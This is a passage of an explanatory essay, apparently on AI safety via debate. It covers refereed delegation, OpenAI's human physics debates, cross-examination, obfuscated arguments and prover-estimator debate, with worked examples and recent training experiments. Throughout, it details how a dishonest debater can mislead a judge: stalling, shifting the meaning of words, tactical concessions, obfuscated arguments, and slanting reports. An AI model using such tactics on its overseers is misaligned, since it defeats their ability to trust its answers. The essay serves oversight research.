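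The size of this sample grows with K², not with the length of the task. K measures how far small changes in people's answers can shift the conclusion. It is low for an average but very high for the question of whether an odd number of people said yes, because a single changed answer reverses the conclusion.

The number of answers sampled doesn't grow, but it can still be large. The written protocol sets it at 192d² log 100, where d is 150K, which comes to about 20 million answers even with K = 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving how the number grows rather than trying to make it small, and a version they checked by computer uses different constants. Still, the result is far from a method for supervising a model with a handful of human ratings.

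The protocol also depends on A writing out the whole argument in steps that people could judge. B finds the mistake by doing the same work and comparing it with A's, which is feasible only if the full list of steps exists and isn't too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the research, explains that this is a serious limit because a model may have learned shortcuts from its training data that no person could judge directly. If spelling them out squared the number of steps, a million-step argument would grow to a trillion steps.

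Letting A write the short version and expand only the step that B disputes works only if B knows which step to dispute. The post describes a number that is the product of two large secret primes. A claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. B can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, so at least one of A's answers must be false. The divergence argument still holds, but B can't use it to identify the false answer, because that would require finding a factor, which neither debater can feasibly do. A false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate is called an obfuscated argument.

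### What ordinary argument lacks

Both servers in refereed delegation run the same program, which fixes every step in advance, so they never have to discuss how to divide the task. Ordinary arguments rarely come with such a program. Debaters first have to agree on a decomposition, and the dispute over the firm's bank account shows how easily they can fail to. Even in computing, a fixed program isn't always available. *Refereed Learning* studies how to judge a model's properties from the outside, and notes that existing refereed delegation methods don't seem to apply directly.

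A program's state at the halfway point also contains everything that the second half will use, but a debater's halfway conclusion, stated in words, usually leaves out some of the assumptions behind it. For example, the first half of an argument might show that the firm earned 100 million, counting the unpaid contract, and the second half might assume that the firm has 100 million to spend. Each half looks reasonable alone, but together they treat money the firm hasn't received as money it can spend.

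The referee can tell at once whether two hashes match, but sentences are harder to compare, and debaters can exploit ambiguity or avoid answering. Computing at least has ways to handle a party that doesn't answer. For example, in the dispute system that *Dave* (2024) describes, a party that runs out of time forfeits the match.

Exact comparison is difficult even for computers. Arun and colleagues point out that computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Different hardware may add the same numbers in different orders, so two honest servers can produce different hashes. The researchers had to write software that enforces a fixed order, which added around 60% overhead to running and training a small Llama model on one type of processor. Two honest debaters who word the same point differently can also appear to disagree, but no software can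 set a standard order for an argument.

Chance causes another difficulty. Suppose Alice has to simulate a year of weather and reports rain every day. Rain is plausible on any single day, so Bob can't point to a false step, even though a whole year of it is absurd. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their halving method works only when each step has a definite result. In the doubly-efficient protocol, both debaters supply a random number at each step, and the two numbers together determine what happens, so neither debater can choose the outcome. But this requires someone to state the probability at every step, which people seldom do when they argue.

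Finally, a person may not judge one step of an argument as reliably as a referee can rerun one step of a program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow for people who disagree with each other, but leave open what happens when people consistently get certain questions wrong. In slides about the work, they warn that debaters may exploit such questions. Because the verdict depends on one step, a dishonest debater can win with a single false step that people reliably accept.

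## Keeping debaters to fixed claims in ordinary language

A debate in ordinary language needs rules that make the debaters commit to fixed claims. The OpenAI team behind the 2019 physics debates looked for such rules that year and in 2020.

### Physics puzzles with human debaters

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one by any means that worked. The judge knew less physics than either debater. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They set the target this high because they were looking for rules that made lying a losing strategy, and a small statistical edge for honesty wouldn't have shown that they had found such rules.

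Good questions were hard to find because they had to confuse attentive judges, yet the debaters had to understand them well enough to be sure of the answer. A question about slinkies was difficult because videos show what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily explain why.

In the first debates, the debaters took turns writing free text of up to 350 characters, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the results. Many of the workers rushed, but the debates still didn't work reliably when the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

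In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater evaded the question by asking what "varying" meant, then asked a new question. They were trying to stall and take control of the debate's direction.

A more careful judge couldn't have fixed this problem. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes compared the judge to someone listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. The judge can't tell which accusation to pursue just by reading closely. The debaters know which mistake is real, so the rules should use that knowledge.

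Barnes also said in the interview that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The team played debates, saw what went wrong, and changed the rules, so the evidence for each rule is mostly worked examples and the researchers' own impressions.

### Explicit sub-claims and objections

Under the 2019 rules, both debaters write at the same time. Each supports a position with two to four claims, and the whole argument must fit in 250 characters. Each then has another 250 characters to object to the other's claims or to the way those claims fit together. The debater who receives an objection must concede it or challenge it. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's argument, and a challenged one may become the subject of the next round.

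A debater must either write an objection into its own case or defend the claim under attack. This rule blocks the simplest evasion, which is to ignore the objection and go back to a favorite point. Suppose the loss side objects to the claim that the contract belongs to this year. The profit side can't respond by talking about the bank's credit limit. It has to accept the objection or defend the claim, so the transcript records either a shared premise or a contested one.

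The judge is told to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. A debater who tells one clear lie therefore loses, and the judge can believe anything both debaters accept. Both debaters could in fact be lying, but Barnes and colleagues replied that the rules only need to make honesty the best strategy. They did worry that, during training, a judge who rewards only perfect honesty would give a dishonest debater no reason to become slightly more honest.

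They were also unsure what judges should infer from a concession. They asked judges to assume that a conceded objection would probably have held up, but then said they were pretty sure this was wrong. A debater with a 10% chance of winning should raise any objection that has a better than 10% chance of succeeding. The opponent should challenge it only if doing so gives them a better chance of winning than conceding. A debater can therefore concede for tactical reasons, so the list of shared premises may include claims that one side believes are false.

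The team had both sides build their cases at once, even though this produces parallel cases in the opening round, because a dishonest debater who set up the framework first often left the honest one with nothing to do except attack it. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a later rule that deals with frameworks more directly. It adds to every round the question of which main answer is better, given all the questions and answers in that round. A debater can then accept every claim an opponent makes and dispute only what follows from them. In the earlier example of the bank balance, the profit side could accept that the balance fell by 2 million and still deny that this means a loss.

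### Choosing one claim to pursue

Each new round is about a single challenged objection. The debaters write new sub-claims for this narrower dispute and continue until nobody challenges anything or they reach a fixed number of rounds. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate, and the judge concentrates on that round, using the others only for context. By 2020, judges had five minutes to do this, according to Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, which sought people "very good at argumentation and deception" to try to beat trained honest debaters.

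This rule stops a debater from steering attention away from a weak point, as long as the right person chooses the next claim. In 2019 the team let the dishonest debater choose, to make the test as hard as possible. Choosing at random between the two debaters' preferences lets a dishonest debater return to the same question at every opportunity, so the debate may never reach a claim simple enough to judge.

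Their solution was to make debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next claim. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one is picked at random to choose, and if neither is, the debate ends.

Suppose a win earns 10 points and each choice deducts 1. The loss side uses one choice to move from the profit to the year of the contract, and another to move to the customer's acceptance of the work. It wins there and ends up with 8 points. A dishonest debater who uses three choices on detours through the bank's credit limit finds no mistake, and loses both the debate and 3 points. Using choices is worthwhile only for a debater who knows where a real mistake is, so the rule reveals the contested premise without requiring the judge to guess.

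### Better answers instead of true claims

The team also stopped asking judges whether a claim was true. Even a simple sentence can be unclear in this respect, such as "The king of France is bald" when France has no king, and a debater under pressure can exploit that ambiguity. Under the later rules, each round consists of questions, and the judge decides which debater's answer is better.

Suppose the question is whether the customer accepted the work by December, and the customer had accepted everything except the final report. The profit side might say that "yes" is close enough, or complain that the question has no proper answer. If the loss side answers "everything except the report, which the customer accepted in January," the judge can prefer that answer without declaring "yes" false.

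Debaters may also give their own answers to each other's sub-questions, which makes it easier to compare the two cases line by line and see which premises they share.

Debaters can also include uncertainty in their answers, but counting wins then rewards overconfidence. If one debater is 99.99% sure of something and the other correctly gives it a 98% chance, the overconfident answer will look better 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore proposed scoring debaters on how accurate their probabilities are.

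"Better" is also a looser standard than "true." Barnes told Filan about American policy debates in which teams argue that the judges have a moral duty to vote for them. An AI debater could similarly argue that its answer is better because choosing it would do some good in the world. She thought rules could forbid this but didn't want them to, because they would also rule out questions about what somebody should do.

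### Cross-examination

Focusing on one claim at a time made ambiguity harder to deal with. When the judge sees only a small part of an argument, a debater can give a word one meaning in that part and another elsewhere.

The team ran into this problem in a debate about an iceberg that contains an air bubble and floats in a tub. The dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it includes the air, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack, and an honest opponent limited to 250 characters could hardly explain the trick.

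Barnes first considered making debaters write down every claim they might later need, but no such list could be complete. A conversation with Chelsea Voss led to a better idea. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. Because the copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, it can't adjust its answer to suit what came later. A statement then means whatever the debater would have said it meant immediately after writing it. It is easy to save such a copy of a language model, though impossible with a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running several copies, or removing the other messages from the model's context before questioning it.

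Here is how it would work in the profit debate. The profit side makes two claims:

1. The customer signed off the work in December.
2. If the customer signed off the work in December, the contract belongs to this year.

"Signed off" could mean that somebody at the customer's warehouse signed the delivery note, or that the customer formally accepted the work. Suppose the warehouse signed the note in December, but the customer didn't formally accept the work until January, and the accounting rules require formal acceptance. If the loss side attacks the first claim, the profit side produces the delivery note. If the loss side attacks the second, the profit side says it obviously meant formal acceptance, and accepted work counts. Each defense is sound, but they rely on different meanings of "signed off".

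Before deciding what to attack, the loss side questions a copy of the profit side as it was when it wrote the two claims. It asks, "Does 'signed off' mean signing the delivery note or accepting the work?" The copy can't tell which claim the loss side will attack.

| The copy's answer | The loss side accepts | The loss side disputes | What the judge checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the delivery note | claim 1 | claim 2 | whether the accounting rules accept a signed note |
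| Accepting the work | claim 2 | claim 1 | the date on the acceptance certificate |
| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | neither yet | the wording | two contradictory answers |

If the answer is consistent, one claim becomes a shared premise and the other a point of divergence. To deal with inconsistent answers, the 2019 rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and show the judge any of the replies. If the copy refuses to answer, the debater can quote the refusal. The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what a debater quotes.

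In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class thought to be larger that includes problems with exponentially long proofs. It can hold debaters to details that would never fit into a transcript, although this result again assumes unlimited computing power. In practice, Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination seemed to help, but they expected it to make training unstable, because a dishonest debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent, a copy of itself, while still agreeing with its own earlier copies.

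### What if both answers are the same?

For human debates, the team needed a substitute for copying. In one version, the debaters replayed an earlier round whenever a cross-examination answer surprised the opponent, but this required good faith. In another, which the team hadn't tested, each side had two debaters. Suppose a debater on the profit side, asked what "signed off" means, gives a suspiciously convenient definition. That debater's partner, who has been out of the room, reads the debate only up to the original claim and answers the same question. The loss side's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and wins the debate for that side by correctly guessing which answer came from the partner who had read less.

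Readers of the post by Barnes and colleagues asked what would happen if the two answers were the same, or differed only in style. The guess would then have an even chance of being right, so any team with a lower chance of winning the debate should challenge as soon as possible. Canceling the challenge when the answers match wouldn't be enough, because the challenging team would still have gained a second member who had read the whole debate.

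One reader proposed asking only yes-or-no questions and giving the challenger an outright win if the two answers differ. But partners could agree to say "yes" to everything, and a challenger could ask something so obscure that two honest partners would disagree. Another reader pointed out that answers shouldn't be compared word for word, since "dog" and "canine" should count as the same answer unless the difference matters to the dispute.

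The objection is weaker when the debaters are AI systems. If every copy gives the same answer, the opponent has obtained a commitment, which was the purpose of asking. Differences in wording remain a problem, because someone has to decide whether "accepted" and "approved" contradict each other. Letting a debater ask ten times and pick the worst reply also puts honest debaters at greater risk. If an honest debater words one answer in twenty badly, the opponent will get at least one badly worded answer about 40% of the time.

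Consistent debaters still have some freedom over what else they convey. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyzes a formal version of debate with cross-examination. It shows that a debater can slant its reports by amounts too small to make it lose the debate, and that the information these slants give the judge about an unrelated matter can add up over many rounds. In an ordinary debate, the loss side might win honestly while choosing true details that also make the finance director look careless.

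### The obfuscated argument

All these rules rely on the honest debater knowing which claim to attack. Barnes found a case where this failed while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was sure that it would without friction, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine.

The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, by which the pressure in a fluid is lower where it flows faster, as long as the fluid loses no energy and stays at the same height. By this principle, the pressure seemed to be higher in one pipe than in the other, and higher pressure makes water squirt further. Barnes, the honest debater, was pretty sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. She could still have offered the judge the argument about perpetual motion, but the judge would then have had to weigh one complete argument against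 another, which the rules were meant to avoid.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Their example is a version of the earlier puzzle about the product of two large primes, using the number RSA-2048. The honest debater can learn from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but not which range contains a factor.

The dishonest debater can then make the same complaint in return. The proof that the test works has many steps, and one of them must be wrong, though it's impossible to say which. The judge hears two debaters insist that there is a flaw somewhere in the other's argument, and neither can point to it. (Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular example to defeat debate, because an honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors.)

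Their example from formal logic shows why the honest debater can't do better. The dishonest debater wants to prove a false statement F, and picks another statement, A, that has an even chance of being true. The dishonest debater then claims that A is true and that A implies F. "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. The dishonest debater then divides each claim in the same way, using two more statements, B and C, that also have even chances of being true.

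| What is actually the case | The only false claim of the four |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B implies A |
| A is false, B is false | If B implies A, then A is true |
| A is true, C is true | C implies that A implies F |
| A is true, C is false | If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F |

The honest debater knows that one of the four claims is false, but each has only a 25% chance of being false. After ten divisions there are 1,024 claims, each with about a 0.1% chance of being false. The honest debater should accept any one of them if asked about it alone, but can't accept them all, because together they imply F. Under the divergence argument, the honest debater must still reject at least one claim, but any claim it picks is almost certainly true.

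An argument can contain several errors that an opponent is unlikely to find. Barnes and colleagues return to counting, with debaters who know the exact total for a large range but can only estimate the totals for most of its parts. A dishonest debater who overstates the total spreads the excess evenly, so each part's claimed total looks close to its estimate. If 8 of 1,024 entries are false, an honest debater who halves the range ten times, choosing a half at random each time, will reach a false entry less than 1% of the time.

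Debaters can also build such arguments in ordinary language. They pick a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the sub-claim is true and that it supports their answer, then do the same for each of those two claims. After enough repetitions, they either end up defending something true or have collected so many false assumptions that the false answer follows easily.

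A dishonest debater can undermine training without winning. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that obfuscated arguments can force a draw, and a method that keeps producing draws can't train debaters to be honest.

### Why the judge can't simply reject long arguments

A judge who distrusts any argument with many steps that all have to be right will also distrust some honest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about the physics puzzles, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement on any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is hard for someone who doesn't know much physics.

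The judge also can't insist that debaters give their real reasons. A physicist may see the answer at once because of experience with similar problems, but a layperson can't check that experience. Even an honest physicist therefore has to build a longer argument for the judge, and may not spot an error in it quickly, because the physicist didn't reach the answer that way.

One reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could search the other's for contradictions and unsupported statements. The team agreed that this would work, but as in doubly-efficient debate, the arguments must be short enough to write out in full. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, for now, a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw. The argument has to be small, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes.

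How often obfuscated arguments would defeat a well-trained opponent is still unclear. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, say that obfuscation emerged naturally in this work with human debaters. Barnes was more cautious, telling Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown it by experiment. They had built several such arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone with practice could produce them reliably. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the team replied that it hadn't tested this systematically.

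Researchers have since proposed making one debater estimate how likely the other's sub-claims are to be true, and checking a random sample of the sub-claims in a shared argument.

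## Prover-estimator debate: one side argues and the other estimates

An honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument knows that its conclusion is false but can't tell which sub-claim to attack. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose rules under which the honest debater doesn't have to pick one. A debater called the prover divides the claim into sub-claims, and the other, called the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong, so if neither debater can find the flaw, the estimator wins.

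The first version of the paper appeared in June 2025, and a version from July 2026 corrects an error in its main theorem.

### The moves and the payoffs

The paper calls the prover Alice and the estimator Bob. A debate between them goes like this:

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also divides the claim into sub-claims.
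3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. He may let it depend on the earlier ones, for example by saying that if one document is wrong, the next probably is too.
4. The aggregation rule turns Bob's new probabilities into a probability for the claim that Alice divided. Alice gains if this differs from his earlier figure in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
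5. Alice chooses one of the sub-claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. When they reach a claim that the judge can check directly, Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high, and the judge's finding settles who gains.

(Strictly, in step 4 the protocol draws "true" or "false" at random for each sub-claim, using Bob's probabilities, and applies the rule to the results. This comes to the same thing on average. In step 6 it asks Alice for her evidence without showing her the rest of the debate, so that she can't adapt it to the path the debate took.)

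Alice's payoff in each round is

stake × direction × (new probability − old probability)

where the direction is +1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". In the last round, the judge's finding counts as a new probability of 1 or 0. There is also an opening reward, which Alice receives with whatever probability Bob gave to her answer. Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's total.

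The stakes rise in each round by a factor called ρ, which measures how far small errors about the sub-claims can shift the conclusion.

### A round with numbers

Suppose the question is whether the customer accepted the firm's work by December. Alice correctly says it did. She points to a certificate, an email and an entry in the customer's purchasing system, and claims that each dates the acceptance to December. Under the agreed rule, two of the three are enough.

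The conclusion is reversed only if at least two of the three sub-claims are wrong. An error of a given size on every document can therefore make the error in the conclusion at most 1.5 times as large, so ρ is 1.5. Scaled to whole numbers, the stakes are 4 points for the opening reward, 6 for the first round and 9 for the judge's check.

Bob says there is a 40% chance that the customer accepted the work by December, and Alice says this is too low. If Bob now admits that all three documents say December, his new probabilities imply 100%, and Alice gains 6 × (1 − 0.4) = 3.6 points.

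Bob can avoid this by staying consistent. He gives a 40% chance that all three documents say December, and a 20% chance for each document that it is the only one that does. Each document then has a 60% chance of saying December and the conclusion stays at 40%, so Alice gains nothing in the first round. But she can now pick any document for the judge to read, and she gains 9 × (1 − 0.6) = 3.6 points.

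| | Stake | Bob is honest throughout | Bob says 40%, then tells the truth | Bob says 40% and stays consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening reward (average) | 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| First round | 6 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Judge's check | 9 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Alice's total | | 4 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Against an honest Alice, the best Bob can do is tell the truth and lose 4 points. He can split one large error into several smaller ones, but this doesn't help him because the stakes rise as fast as the errors shrink.

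### When the prover lies

Now suppose Alice defends a false statement with the obfuscated argument from formal logic, which ends in four claims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. For simplicity, we treat the four claims as the result of a single division.

Bob gives the main statement a probability of zero. He gives each of the four claims a 75% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false. These figures also imply a probability of zero for the main statement, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. She picks a claim and says that 75% is too low. Three times out of four she is right and gains a quarter of the stake, but one time in four she is wrong and loses three quarters of it. Her average gain is zero, and it would also be zero if she said "too high". She also misses the opening reward, because Bob gave her answer a probability of zero.

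Bob only has to give probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, on average over many questions, so he doesn't need to find the flaw. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare this to reviewing a program that puts all its logic into one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer may not know either. Under the new rules, the reviewer can say so, and the programmer has to provide tests that would convince someone who doubts any single test.

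### What happens to the structure of the debate

Only Alice divides the claim into sub-claims, so two complete rival cases can't arise. In the dispute over the bank balance, the loss side brought its own figures and its own rule for combining them. Here, Bob can object only by giving low probabilities to Alice's sub-claims, so every disagreement is about one of them.

Disagreement also becomes a matter of degree. Alice says that the certificate gives a date in December, Bob says there is a 60% chance of this, and the gap between them is the point of divergence. There may be no crux. Even if the judge confirms Alice's claim, the main question remains open, because the rule requires two documents. The check is still useful because it shows how far off Bob's estimate was, and the payoffs in the earlier rounds connect that estimate to his answer on the main question.

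Alice also chooses which part of her own argument to examine. Under the earlier rules, this would have let her steer the debate away from a flaw. Here she gains from leading the judge to a sound sub-claim only if Bob has underrated it.

The drawback is that Bob can't argue against Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol lacks the arguments and counterarguments of the 2018 game. If the customer withdrew its acceptance in a later letter and Alice leaves this out, Bob can lower his estimates, but he can't show the judge the letter.

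The formal protocol also takes the aggregation rule as given. In an ordinary argument, Alice would have to list the rule among her sub-claims so that Bob could assign a low probability to the claim that a fall in the bank balance means a loss.

### Stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors about the sub-claims grow by at most a factor of ρ on the way to the conclusion. If Bob's probability for every sub-claim is within ε of the truth, the probability he implies for the conclusion must be within ρε of the truth. (Li and colleagues study the same quantity, under the name of fractional block sensitivity, in a later protocol.)

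The 2025 version defined stability differently, and this caused the error in the theorem. It used Bob's probability for each sub-claim given the answers to the earlier ones, and it required errors to shrink between the sub-claims and the conclusion. The difference matters when Bob says that sub-claims fail together. Suppose all three documents say December, but Bob claims there is a 10% chance that none of them do. He is off by 10% on each document taken alone and by 10% on the conclusion, so the error hasn't shrunk. But he also implies that if the certificate is wrong, the email is certainly wrong too, which is an error of 100%. The old definition didn't protect against such estimates. The corrected one uses the overall probability of each sub-claim and allows errors to grow. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake.

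An argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be right has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the whole. The corrected rules allow such arguments but reward an honest prover very little for them. If the judge's final check has a stake of 1, and each line of argument goes through d divisions, an honest Alice can count on a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1).

Suppose she has a proof of 1,024 steps and halves it ten times. Each halving has a ρ of 2, so she can count on 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. A judge who picked one step at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding a single error. For this kind of argument, the guarantee is no better than random checking.

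The protocol works best when evidence is redundant. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe an argument in which 90% confidence in each sub-claim justifies, say, 95% confidence in the conclusion. They say such arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports each point the judge has to check, because a majority vote over the evidence corrects for individual mistakes.

But somebody has to know that the evidence is independent. If a clerk copied the date from the certificate into the email and the purchasing system, the three documents count as only one piece of evidence for it. The judge can't discover this by checking the documents one at a time.

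An unstable argument makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* explains that the protocol returns no answer to questions where stability fails, so it wouldn't be very useful if this happened to a large share of them. The one exception is when Alice makes an argument stable by taking a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. Safety then depends on the evidence being independent, because otherwise the vote can support a false conclusion.

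### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem is about average results over many questions. It assumes that Alice has a strategy that would answer every sub-claim in her argument correctly, and that the argument is ρ-stable. Each assumption may fail on a small share ε of the questions. The proof then establishes two bounds:

- On any question where both assumptions hold, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however much computing power Bob has.
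- Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with comparable computing needs who limits her average payoff to P/ρ^(d+1) + η. P is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is an error term that shrinks as Bob uses more computing power.

The second bound needs neither assumption, which is why dishonest provers can't profit from unstable arguments.

Together, the bounds limit how often Alice can be wrong. If she answers a share γ of the questions wrongly, she earns at most about (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1). If she were honest, she would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1). So if she is doing nearly as well as she can, γ can't be much more than 2ε, and small error terms raise the limit to 5ε. With ε at 1%, she would answer fewer than 5% of the questions wrongly.

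"Doing as well as she can" means that Alice plays the leader's strategy in a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader commits to a strategy first, and the follower chooses the best reply to it. The leader therefore picks the strategy that does best given that reply. Alice leads because an honest Alice does well against any Bob, while the proof can construct a suitable Bob only after Alice's strategy is fixed. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply.

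The guarantee doesn't cover individual debates, so a dishonest Alice may win some of them. The judge's check gives a noisy signal that favors honesty only over many questions.

The first assumption, that Alice can answer her own sub-claims, is also more important than it looks. Irving pointed out in the comments on the *Prover-Estimator Debate* post that a mathematical trick can recode a problem so that it always has plenty of independent evidence. Without the assumption, Alice could use this evidence even though she couldn't evaluate it herself.

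"Comparable" is used here in a theoretical sense, and Bob can need far more computing power than Alice. His strategy may consult hers at every step, and the number of steps grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each division. This factor is 512 with three sub-claims and over a billion with ten, so the result requires q to stay small. η also has to be smaller than the honest payoff, so Bob needs more computing power when arguments are sensitive.

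The proof doesn't provide a way to find Bob, either. It builds his strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. This shows that a small enough Bob exists, but training would have to find him by some other method.

Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows, and the guarantee fails if Alice is much stronger. One reader of the post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same or similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context.

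### Barnes's objection

Barnes commented on the post that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that repeatedly divide a claim. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. The 2026 version keeps the title, though according to its abstract, the protocol "mitigates" the problem.

She pointed out that a judge could always reject obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting honest arguments that are long and sensitive while rejecting false ones that look the same.

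The two arguments about RSA-2048 show the difference. Mathematicians could quickly find a wrong step in the proof that the primality test works because they understand the concepts behind it, but nobody can feasibly find the false claim about factors. Barnes wanted a protocol that could distinguish these cases. She said prover-estimator debate doesn't solve the examples in her original post. Brown-Cohen and colleagues agree that it can't distinguish true from false arguments when the division is unstable.

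She also objected that the stability condition ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof. The 2026 correction partly addresses this by letting errors grow, but the payoff for the 1,024-step proof shows that this helps little in practice.

Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment. He wanted more experiments with people and more datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, because he thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the safety case sketch, pressed Barnes on why the result shouldn't change people's minds. He suggested that if most people hadn't realized that obfuscation threatens only the acceptance of honest arguments, the paper should be significant news to them. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem that way.

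The disagreement is therefore mostly about what people believed beforehand. The theorem is real progress for anyone who feared that an obfuscated argument would necessarily earn a dishonest debater a draw, but it is much less help in judging how many true answers have stable arguments. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments could have built more stable cases from independent lines of evidence. The argument about perpetual motion in the water-pipe debate might have been one such line. But she also suggested that a model translating a language without parallel texts might know the right answer and have no compact, stable argument for it.

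Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if judges have a consistent bias, such as rating every unpleasant claim as improbable. Bob could predict the biased answers, but they may contradict each other, and Alice could exploit the inconsistency. If he stays consistent, she can exploit his disagreement with the judge. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. A biased judge could go wrong even after checking every branch of an argument, and debate is only a faster way to approximate that full check. He thought some protocols might withstand some kinds of bias.

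### Tests with language models

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first complete test of the protocol with trained language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model played the prover and the estimator. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge and checked the final claims several times each, with a majority vote deciding.

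Training ran for up to 100 rounds, and in each round the models debated every sampled claim three times. The estimator was updated after every round to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. The prover was updated after every fifth round, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behavior barely changed. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to train for 120 rounds.

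A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's first sub-claim didn't represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that the payoffs may favor honesty in theory but that standard training fails to find the honest strategy, and they say this failure isn't merely a matter of scale. Their experiment can't really rule out scale as the whole explanation. They list small models and shallow debates among their limitations, and the payoffs can't reward good sub-claims if the prover can't produce related ones. Their training also differed from the theory because the estimator learned from the true labels of sub-claims, whereas the protocol gives it the negative of the prover's payoff. They didn't test obfuscated arguments.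 The results are best read as a warning that researchers need competent decompositions before they test the incentives.

Their plan for further work takes this into account. They would first make sure that the models standing in for the judge give consistent verdicts, using final claims that a program can check exactly. They would then collect sub-claims that bear on the claim above them, and train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable. They also suggest restricting sub-claims to a few types, such as quoting evidence or stating that one claim follows from another. They would introduce hidden flaws only once the two models can train together stably.

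*Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still lists such tests as future work. According to the agenda, the main debate experiments of 2024 used protocols closer to the original game. It proposes implementing a version with probabilities, using existing models and datasets such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and measuring how well it works. It also proposes experiments on how small changes in the inputs affect debate and similar methods, and reports no known earlier work on this.

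Pfau proposed a test of whether stable arguments are available outside mathematics and code. The debaters read a textbook's proof that the judge can't see, and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. Checking whether a proof is valid wouldn't show which debater is right, because a dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

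## Checking a shared argument by sampling its sub-claims

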